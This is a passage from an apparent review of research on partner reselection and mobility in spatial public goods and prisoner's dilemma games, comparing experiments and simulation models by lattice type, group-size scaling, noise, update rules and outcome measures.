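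*Human cooperation in changing groups in a large-scale public goods game* (Otten, Frey and colleagues, 2022) uses much larger data from an online game. About 135,000 players made 1.5 million decisions in 11,300 groups, whose membership changed about 234,000 times. Membership changes were associated with lower cooperation. Newcomers contributed less than established members but became more like them over time. This pattern could help explain why a reward for staying supports contributions in the simulations, although the players in the model have no sense of being new. The online data can't establish how much of the decline the changes caused, because people may also leave groups that are already failing.

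Movement may increase cooperation more when people can also enforce it. *Social Norms, Endogenous Sorting and the Culture of Cooperation* (2018) let participants move between groups with different rules for sanctions and try to agree on how members should behave. Effective sanctioning emerged quickly, with little need for costly punishment. In Gross, Götz and colleagues (2025), *Free mobility across group boundaries promotes intergroup cooperation*, 366 participants stayed in fixed groups of three but could reward someone from their own group or another one. When they could choose which group to meet, most chose their own, but the few who met outsiders were enough to increase contributions that benefited both groups. Because nobody changed groups and rewards accounted for much of the effect, this result is only weak evidence about the effect of leaving a group.

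### People moving on a grid

None of these experiments placed groups on a grid. Antonioni, Tomassini and Sánchez (2015) used a grid in *Short-Range Mobility and the Evolution of Cooperation*, but for a two-player game, the prisoner's dilemma. The 80 participants were split into four sessions of 20, each played on an 8 × 8 grid whose edges wrapped around. In every round, participants chose either to cooperate with all their neighbours or to defect against all of them, and could then move to an adjacent empty cell. They saw what their neighbours had done but not what they had earned.

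Two cooperators earned 6 each, and two defectors earned 2 each. When a defector met a cooperator, the defector earned 8 and the cooperator earned 0. Cooperating therefore lowered a player's own payoff by 2 and raised the partner's by 6. A two-player public goods game has the same ratio of loss to gain at r = 1.5.

Cooperation fell from about 40 per cent at the start to about 20 per cent, which is close to the level in earlier experiments on fixed grids. Movement therefore does not seem to have helped, but Antonioni and colleagues did not run a condition without movement for comparison. Small clusters of cooperators formed but broke up within a few rounds, as those on the edge left or began to defect.

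The average number of neighbours nevertheless rose from 2.4 to about four. Both cooperators and defectors moved less when they had more cooperating neighbours, as they would under a rule based on satisfaction. Cooperators moved somewhat more than defectors overall, and by the end only 10 to 20 per cent of participants were moving each round.

According to Antonioni and colleagues, the failure occurred because a person who moves away from a defector also leaves any cooperators nearby. In other experiments, where people could cut links one at a time, cooperation did increase. Leaving a separate group has the same drawback as leaving a place on the grid, because it ends every partnership at once. Players lose less in the 2020 network model, where they can drop their worst group and keep the others.

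### How far people behave like the model's players

The experiments support the idea that contributors leave when they do badly and that both contributors and free riders prefer cooperative surroundings. They contradict the assumption that free riders do not move. In the separate-group experiments, people also contributed less as groups grew, whereas group size hardly matters to players who follow the 2019 rule. Ehrhart and Keser's evidence that group size matters is weaker than Kobayashi's, because contributions also fell in groups whose size had not changed.

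The rule also makes the model's players raise their contributions too quickly when contributing is clearly worthwhile. Tomassini and Antonioni compare their fixed-network results with experiments by Burton-Chellew and West, in which people played in groups of four with little information. At r = 1.6, people's contributions declined much as they did in the model. At r = 6.4, contributing everything was also best for the individual, because r was well above the group size. People still contributed only about half of their endowment after 20 rounds, while the model's players would have reached full contribution after about 15.

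An experiment with one schedule of returns can't locate the value of r at which leaving starts to help, and 30 rounds with nine people are too few to show whether a large population would eventually settle down. Testing the 2024 results would require groups on a grid, a moving cost and a reward for staying, each with its own comparison condition. Kobayashi's comparison of two moving costs comes closest to part of this design. The cost affected how quickly groups grew and shrank, but not how much people cooperated.

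## How far results from different models agree

Kobayashi's experiment changed only how easily people could move. Simulations from different research groups can rarely be compared as cleanly, because they differ in several settings at once. The table lists the main models, and its last column gives, where possible, the effect compared with the same game without reselection.

| Model | Who reselects | Information used | How often | Empty sites | Update rule | Effect on cooperation |
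|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | everyone | none | every possible partial group in each round | no | death-birth, weak selection | lower threshold for takeover |
| Miszczak, partners from the lattice neighbourhood | a fixed share of players | none | every one or two rounds | no | Fermi | negligible or negative |
| Miszczak, partners from the whole population | a fixed share of players | none | every one or two rounds | no | Fermi | positive with a few roaming agents, negative with many |
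| Yang and Wang | players with a good record organise games | past cooperation | every round | no | Fermi | positive |
| Cardillo and colleagues | everyone | none | every time step | open plane | players copy only higher earners | positive at low speed, negative at high speed |
| Zhang | everyone | how equal nearby payoffs are | a set share of turns | yes | players copy the best earner | positive at moderate rates, negative at high rates |
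| Lee and colleagues | players with a mobile strategy | share of neighbours who cooperate | when fewer than half cooperate | yes | Fermi | positive in sparse populations, negative near the percolation threshold at low r |
| Roca and Helbing | dissatisfied players | own past payoffs | more often the less satisfied they are | yes | dissatisfied players switch, nobody copies | cooperation becomes common at moderate greed |
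| Tomassini and Antonioni, separate groups | dissatisfied players | own payoff | when dissatisfied | groups instead of sites | players adjust contributions | positive |
| *Migration costs and rewarding schemes in spatial public goods games* | dissatisfied players | own payoff | when dissatisfied | groups instead of sites | players adjust contributions | positive with a moving cost and a reward for staying |

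The table can't show why the effects differ. For example, players move through empty sites in both Zhang's model and that of Lee and colleagues, but they use different information and copy by different rules. Other studies have varied some of these choices one at a time, mostly in models where players keep the same partners.

### Scaling r by group size

At r = 4, a contributor gets back 0.8 of each unit in a von Neumann group but only 0.44 in a Moore group. Comparing r/G instead of r corrects for this difference.

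Comparing lattices at the same r/G instead of the same r can reverse a conclusion. Flores and colleagues found that lattices with more neighbours per player needed a higher r to sustain cooperation. But at the same r/G, two-dimensional lattices with more neighbours generally had more cooperators.

The difference is greatest in very large groups. Szolnoki and Perc (2011), in *Group-size effects on the evolution of cooperation*, varied the group size from 5 to 445 on a square lattice. Cooperators died out at r/G = 0.74 in groups of five and at r/G = 0.24 in groups of 301, both slightly below the threshold for survival. The corresponding values of r are 3.7 and about 72. Cooperators in the larger groups can therefore survive at about a third of the r/G needed in groups of five, but they need an r about twenty times as high, so large groups seem worse for cooperation when judged by r alone.

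If group sizes vary within a model, even the mean group size may not fully describe the returns players get. In Miszczak's random von Neumann groups at r = 3.5, if everyone cooperates, each unit contributed returns 1.00 to its contributor on average across all contributions. The average is 1.12 for the contributions players make to the games they organise, because pairs count as much as groups of five in this average.

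### When players take part in several games

If only a player's own game counts, a cooperator earns more than a defector when

r/G > 1/(1 + Δ),

where Δ is the number of cooperating neighbours the cooperator has minus the number the defector has. Group size appears only in r/G, so this ratio is a fair way to compare such games. If all games count, the condition on the von Neumann lattice becomes

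r/G > G/(G + 2Δ₂ + Δ₁).

Δ₂ is the corresponding difference for sites that share two games with the player, and Δ₁ is the difference for sites that share one. Group size now also appears on the right-hand side, and the positions of the cooperators matter. The critical values of r/G therefore differ between lattices, as Flores and colleagues point out.

The table illustrates the problem for a straight border between cooperators and defectors. It gives the value of r/G above which a cooperator on the border earns more than the defector facing it.

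| Neighbourhood | Own game only | All games |
|---|---|---|
| von Neumann | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| Moore | 0.33 | 0.33 |

At r/G = 0.4, the border cooperator earns more in three of these cases but less in the fourth. Simulations on the von Neumann lattice give the opposite order, with cooperators surviving from an r/G of about 0.75 when all games count and about 0.92 when only their own game counts. Dividing r by G corrects for the return on a contribution but not for how games overlap.

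Because payoffs grow with the number of games, Szolnoki and Perc scale the noise parameter κ with group size when all games count. Flores and colleagues use κ = 0.1 whether they count one game or all of them, so noise is weaker relative to payoffs in their five-game runs. This may explain some of the extra cooperation they find when all games count.

The same problem can arise within a single model. Miszczak's players take part in different numbers of games but all have the same κ, so those in fewer games copy more randomly. In Han and colleagues' model, everyone plays the same number of games, so using average instead of total payoffs only changes the strength of selection, which is already weak. The threshold is therefore the same for both.

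### Lattice type

Flores and colleagues compared seven lattices, with 100 runs of 100,000 steps for each setting. The most useful comparison is between the square lattice with von Neumann neighbourhoods and the kagome lattice, a pattern of triangles and hexagons. On both, each player has four neighbours and each group has five members, but adjacent players share one neighbour on the kagome lattice and none on the square lattice.

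When only the player's own game counted, the kagome lattice had more cooperators than the square lattice. With almost no noise, cooperators survived on the kagome lattice from r/G = 0.5, but on the square lattice only above r/G = 1. When all games counted, the square lattice had more cooperators. At r/G = 0.8 and very low noise, cooperators made up about 54 per cent of the population on the square lattice and 22 per cent on the kagome lattice.

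On the kagome lattice, a player shares three games with each of its four neighbours and one with each of eight others. The total is the same as on the square lattice, but more of the shared games are with neighbours.

Even with all games counted, which lattice is better for cooperation depends on how many cooperators there are at the start. When only 10 per cent of players cooperated at first, cooperators could survive on the kagome lattice but died out on the square one. Small clusters are more likely to survive on the kagome lattice, but this advantage doesn't show up in a comparison that starts with equal numbers of cooperators and defectors.

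The games that count towards a player's payoff can also determine whether clusters of cooperators grow at all. On the honeycomb lattice, where each player has three neighbours, clusters can neither grow nor shrink if only the player's own game counts, r/G is between 0.5 and 1, and there is almost no noise. The final share of cooperators then depends mostly on which clusters happened to form at the start. If all of a player's games count, the clusters can grow.

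The number of neighbours does not explain every result. A three-dimensional cubic lattice has groups of seven, like the triangular lattice, but its results did not fit the pattern that Flores and colleagues found in two dimensions.

### Noise and group size

Szolnoki and colleagues tested whether noise has the same effect in games between pairs as in larger groups. They used lattices of 400 to 1,600 sites on a side and scaled both r and κ by group size. On the square lattice, cooperators in pairs survived at the lowest r when noise was moderate, and needed an r/G of about 1 when it was very low or very high. In groups of five, cooperators did best at the lowest noise.

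The same change appeared on the honeycomb lattice and on random networks where everyone has four neighbours. On the triangular lattice, low noise was best even when players interacted in pairs. A player's neighbours on that lattice are often neighbours of one another, and larger groups create similar indirect links on the other lattices. A result about noise from the prisoner's dilemma on a square lattice may therefore not apply to a public goods game on the same lattice.

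Larger groups also have different effects in the two kinds of game. Szolnoki and Perc found that when all of a player's games counted, the minimum r/G at which cooperators survive kept falling as groups grew. It fell furthest when players copied only their four nearest neighbours. When only the player's own game counted and players could copy anyone in any of their groups, the threshold fell up to a certain group size and then rose again.

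*Opportunistic Migration in Spatial Evolutionary Games* (Buesser, Tomassini and Antonioni, 2013), by contrast, found that cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma with movement fell as players interacted over longer distances. With 80 possible partners instead of eight, cooperation was close to its level in a well-mixed population. Defectors could reach across small clusters and exploit many cooperators at once.

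Large fixed groups differ from random ones because their members stay the same, and even a group of 445 contains less than 0.3 per cent of the players on a 400 × 400 lattice. This helps to reconcile Szolnoki and Perc's result with the loss of cooperation that Flores and colleagues found when everyone played with the whole population.

### Update rules when players move

Pires, Erovenko and Broom (2023), in *Network topology and movement cost, not updating mechanism*, tested six update rules with players who move between places on a network. Each player starts at its own home and explores for ten steps, playing with whoever is in the same place. It is more likely to stay with cooperators than with defectors. For example, a player that stays half the time when alone stays with probability 0.97 after meeting one cooperator and 0.03 after meeting one defector.

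After ten steps everyone returns home, and a copy of one player replaces another. The six replacement rules differ in whether birth comes before death, after it or at the same time, and in whether payoffs affect who reproduces or who dies. Pires and colleagues ran each rule on a complete network, where all places are connected, a circle and a star. The circle can be seen as a one-dimensional lattice, but they did not use a square lattice.

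When strategies and the tendency to stay mutated equally often, cooperators did well at low to intermediate moving costs on the complete network and the circle under all six rules. The network and the cost mattered more than the rule. Under two of the rules, for example, defectors had the advantage in populations of every size once the moving cost reached 0.6 on the complete network, but only 0.4 on the circle. For comparison, a player surrounded by cooperators receives 0.4 from them in each step.

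The star was an exception. Cooperators had the advantage at intermediate moving costs under two rules, but defectors had it in large populations under two others, whatever the moving cost. Both strategies had a nearly equal chance of taking over, so small differences between the rules could change which one had the advantage.

Payoffs had a moderate influence under all six rules. A cooperator who spends all ten steps among cooperators without moving has a fitness of 13.6, compared with 10 for a defector who stays alone. When birth depends on fitness, the cooperator is only 1.36 times as likely to reproduce. By contrast, under the Fermi rule with κ = 0.1, a payoff difference of 3.6 makes copying almost certain. The study shows that the order of birth and death often matters little, but not what happens when selection is much stronger or weaker.

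Buesser and colleagues varied the strength of selection and found it decisive. They placed 1,000 players on a half-empty square lattice. On each turn, a player either tried to move or updated its strategy, with equal probability. Players who tried to move tested up to 20 nearby positions and chose the one with the highest payoff.

With eight possible partners, the results for the prisoner's dilemma were as follows:

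- When players copied their most successful neighbour, about a third cooperated, averaged over all the payoff values tested.
- Under the Fermi rule with κ = 1, cooperation died out.
- With κ = 100, almost everyone cooperated.

At κ = 100, a player has a probability of only 0.52 of copying a neighbour who earned 8 more, so copying is almost random. If random copying were the only process, cooperators who began as half the population would on average remain half. Buesser and colleagues attribute the rise in cooperation to movement. Cooperators gather in clusters, where they have many neighbours who might copy them. Defectors at the edge have fewer neighbours and gradually turn into cooperators.

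The two studies also differ in how often players can move between updates. In Pires and colleagues' model, with a population of 50, players have 500 opportunities to move for each replacement, while in Buesser and colleagues' model they have about one attempt to move for each chance to copy. If movement sorts players quickly, the update rule may have little effect on the outcome.

The evidence is also mixed on whether synchronous and asynchronous updating give the same results. *Cooperation in two-dimensional mixed-games* (2015) found the same qualitative results with synchronous, partly asynchronous and fully asynchronous updating. Its players, on a square lattice, played pair games with four fixed neighbours. Miszczak found large differences, but in a group game where some players changed partners. The order of events in that game is also partly unclear. Running both kinds of updating at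 δ = 0 and at δ = 0.1 with one verified program would show whether changing partners causes the difference.

### Run length, lattice size and outcome measures

The studies also differ in how long they run and what they measure.

| Study | Sites on a side | Steps | Main measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miszczak | 16 to 64 | mostly about 2,000 | share of cooperators, averaged over roughly the last 1,000 steps |
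| Buesser and colleagues | about 45 | 1,050 | share of cooperators, averaged over the last 50 steps |
| Flores and colleagues | 100 on the square lattice | 100,000 | final share of cooperators |
| Lee and colleagues | usually 400 | about 10,000 to settle | share of each strategy once stable |
| Szolnoki and Perc | 400 to 1,600 | up to 10 million | threshold r for survival |

Stopping a simulation early can make cooperation look too low or too high. In small groups, cooperators typically decline before they recover. Szolnoki and Perc found the opposite in groups of 445 at r/G = 0.6. Cooperators first spread and reduced the defectors to a small number, but the remaining defectors then had so many cooperators to exploit that they took over.

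A small lattice can also change the effect of a parameter such as group size. A group of 445 would contain 11 per cent of the players on a full 64 × 64 lattice, so the game would be much closer to one played by the whole population. Lee and colleagues repeated their simulations on lattices of other sizes to rule out such effects.

The choice of threshold can reverse the apparent effect of mixing. Random groups of five raise the r that cooperators need to survive but lower the r they need to take over, so someone who measured only takeover would conclude that mixing helps cooperation.

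The final share of cooperators at a single r can also hide an effect. Suppose changing partners lowered both fixed-lattice thresholds, 3.74 and 5.49, by 0.1. Cooperators would then survive at r = 3.7, but nothing would change at r = 5.6 because they had already taken over. Measuring speed avoids this problem but can mislead in another way. In Liu and colleagues' model, cooperators with very few organisers still won, though slowly.

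For rare mutations, Pires and colleagues measure the probability that a single mutant takes over the population. Without selection, this probability is 1/N, or 2 per cent in a population of 50. A cooperator that took over in 3 per cent of runs would therefore count as favoured, even though it usually failed. This measure shows whether selection favours a rare strategy, while lattice runs that start with equal numbers of each strategy show whether an already common one can last.

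### Different definitions and real disagreements

Some apparent disagreements arise because papers use "mobility" to mean different things. Miszczak writes that roaming agents need not be mobile, since they only change partners, but later calls the effect of roaming an effect of mobility. In Pires and colleagues' model, players move but return home before each update. In Zhong and colleagues' optional game, players who move to a new site lose all their accumulated wealth and cannot move again for a set number of steps, so a negative effect of mobility there could partly reflect these penalties.

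"Noise" can also refer to either copying errors or, as in Zhang's model, randomness in where players move. A finding that moderate noise in movement helps players find better places therefore doesn't show whether copying errors help.

Models called "public goods games" can have different payoffs. In Pires and colleagues' version, the benefit is ten times the cost, but only the other members share it. Contributors therefore get nothing back from their own contribution, whatever the group size, so dividing ten by group size would not give their return.

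Results for sparse populations still seem to conflict. In *Spatial social dilemmas* (2015), players in pair games move at random on a partly filled square lattice, and cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma does not survive at low densities. Lee and colleagues also let players move to empty sites on a square lattice, but found the largest gains in sparse populations. Their players respond to how neighbours behave instead of moving at random, and their small groups make the dilemma mild.

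Either difference could explain the result. *Spatial social dilemmas* also reports that the effect of random movement depends on the details of how players move. Running Lee and colleagues' model at the same density and r, but with players who leave at random, would show how much of the gain comes from responding to neighbours.
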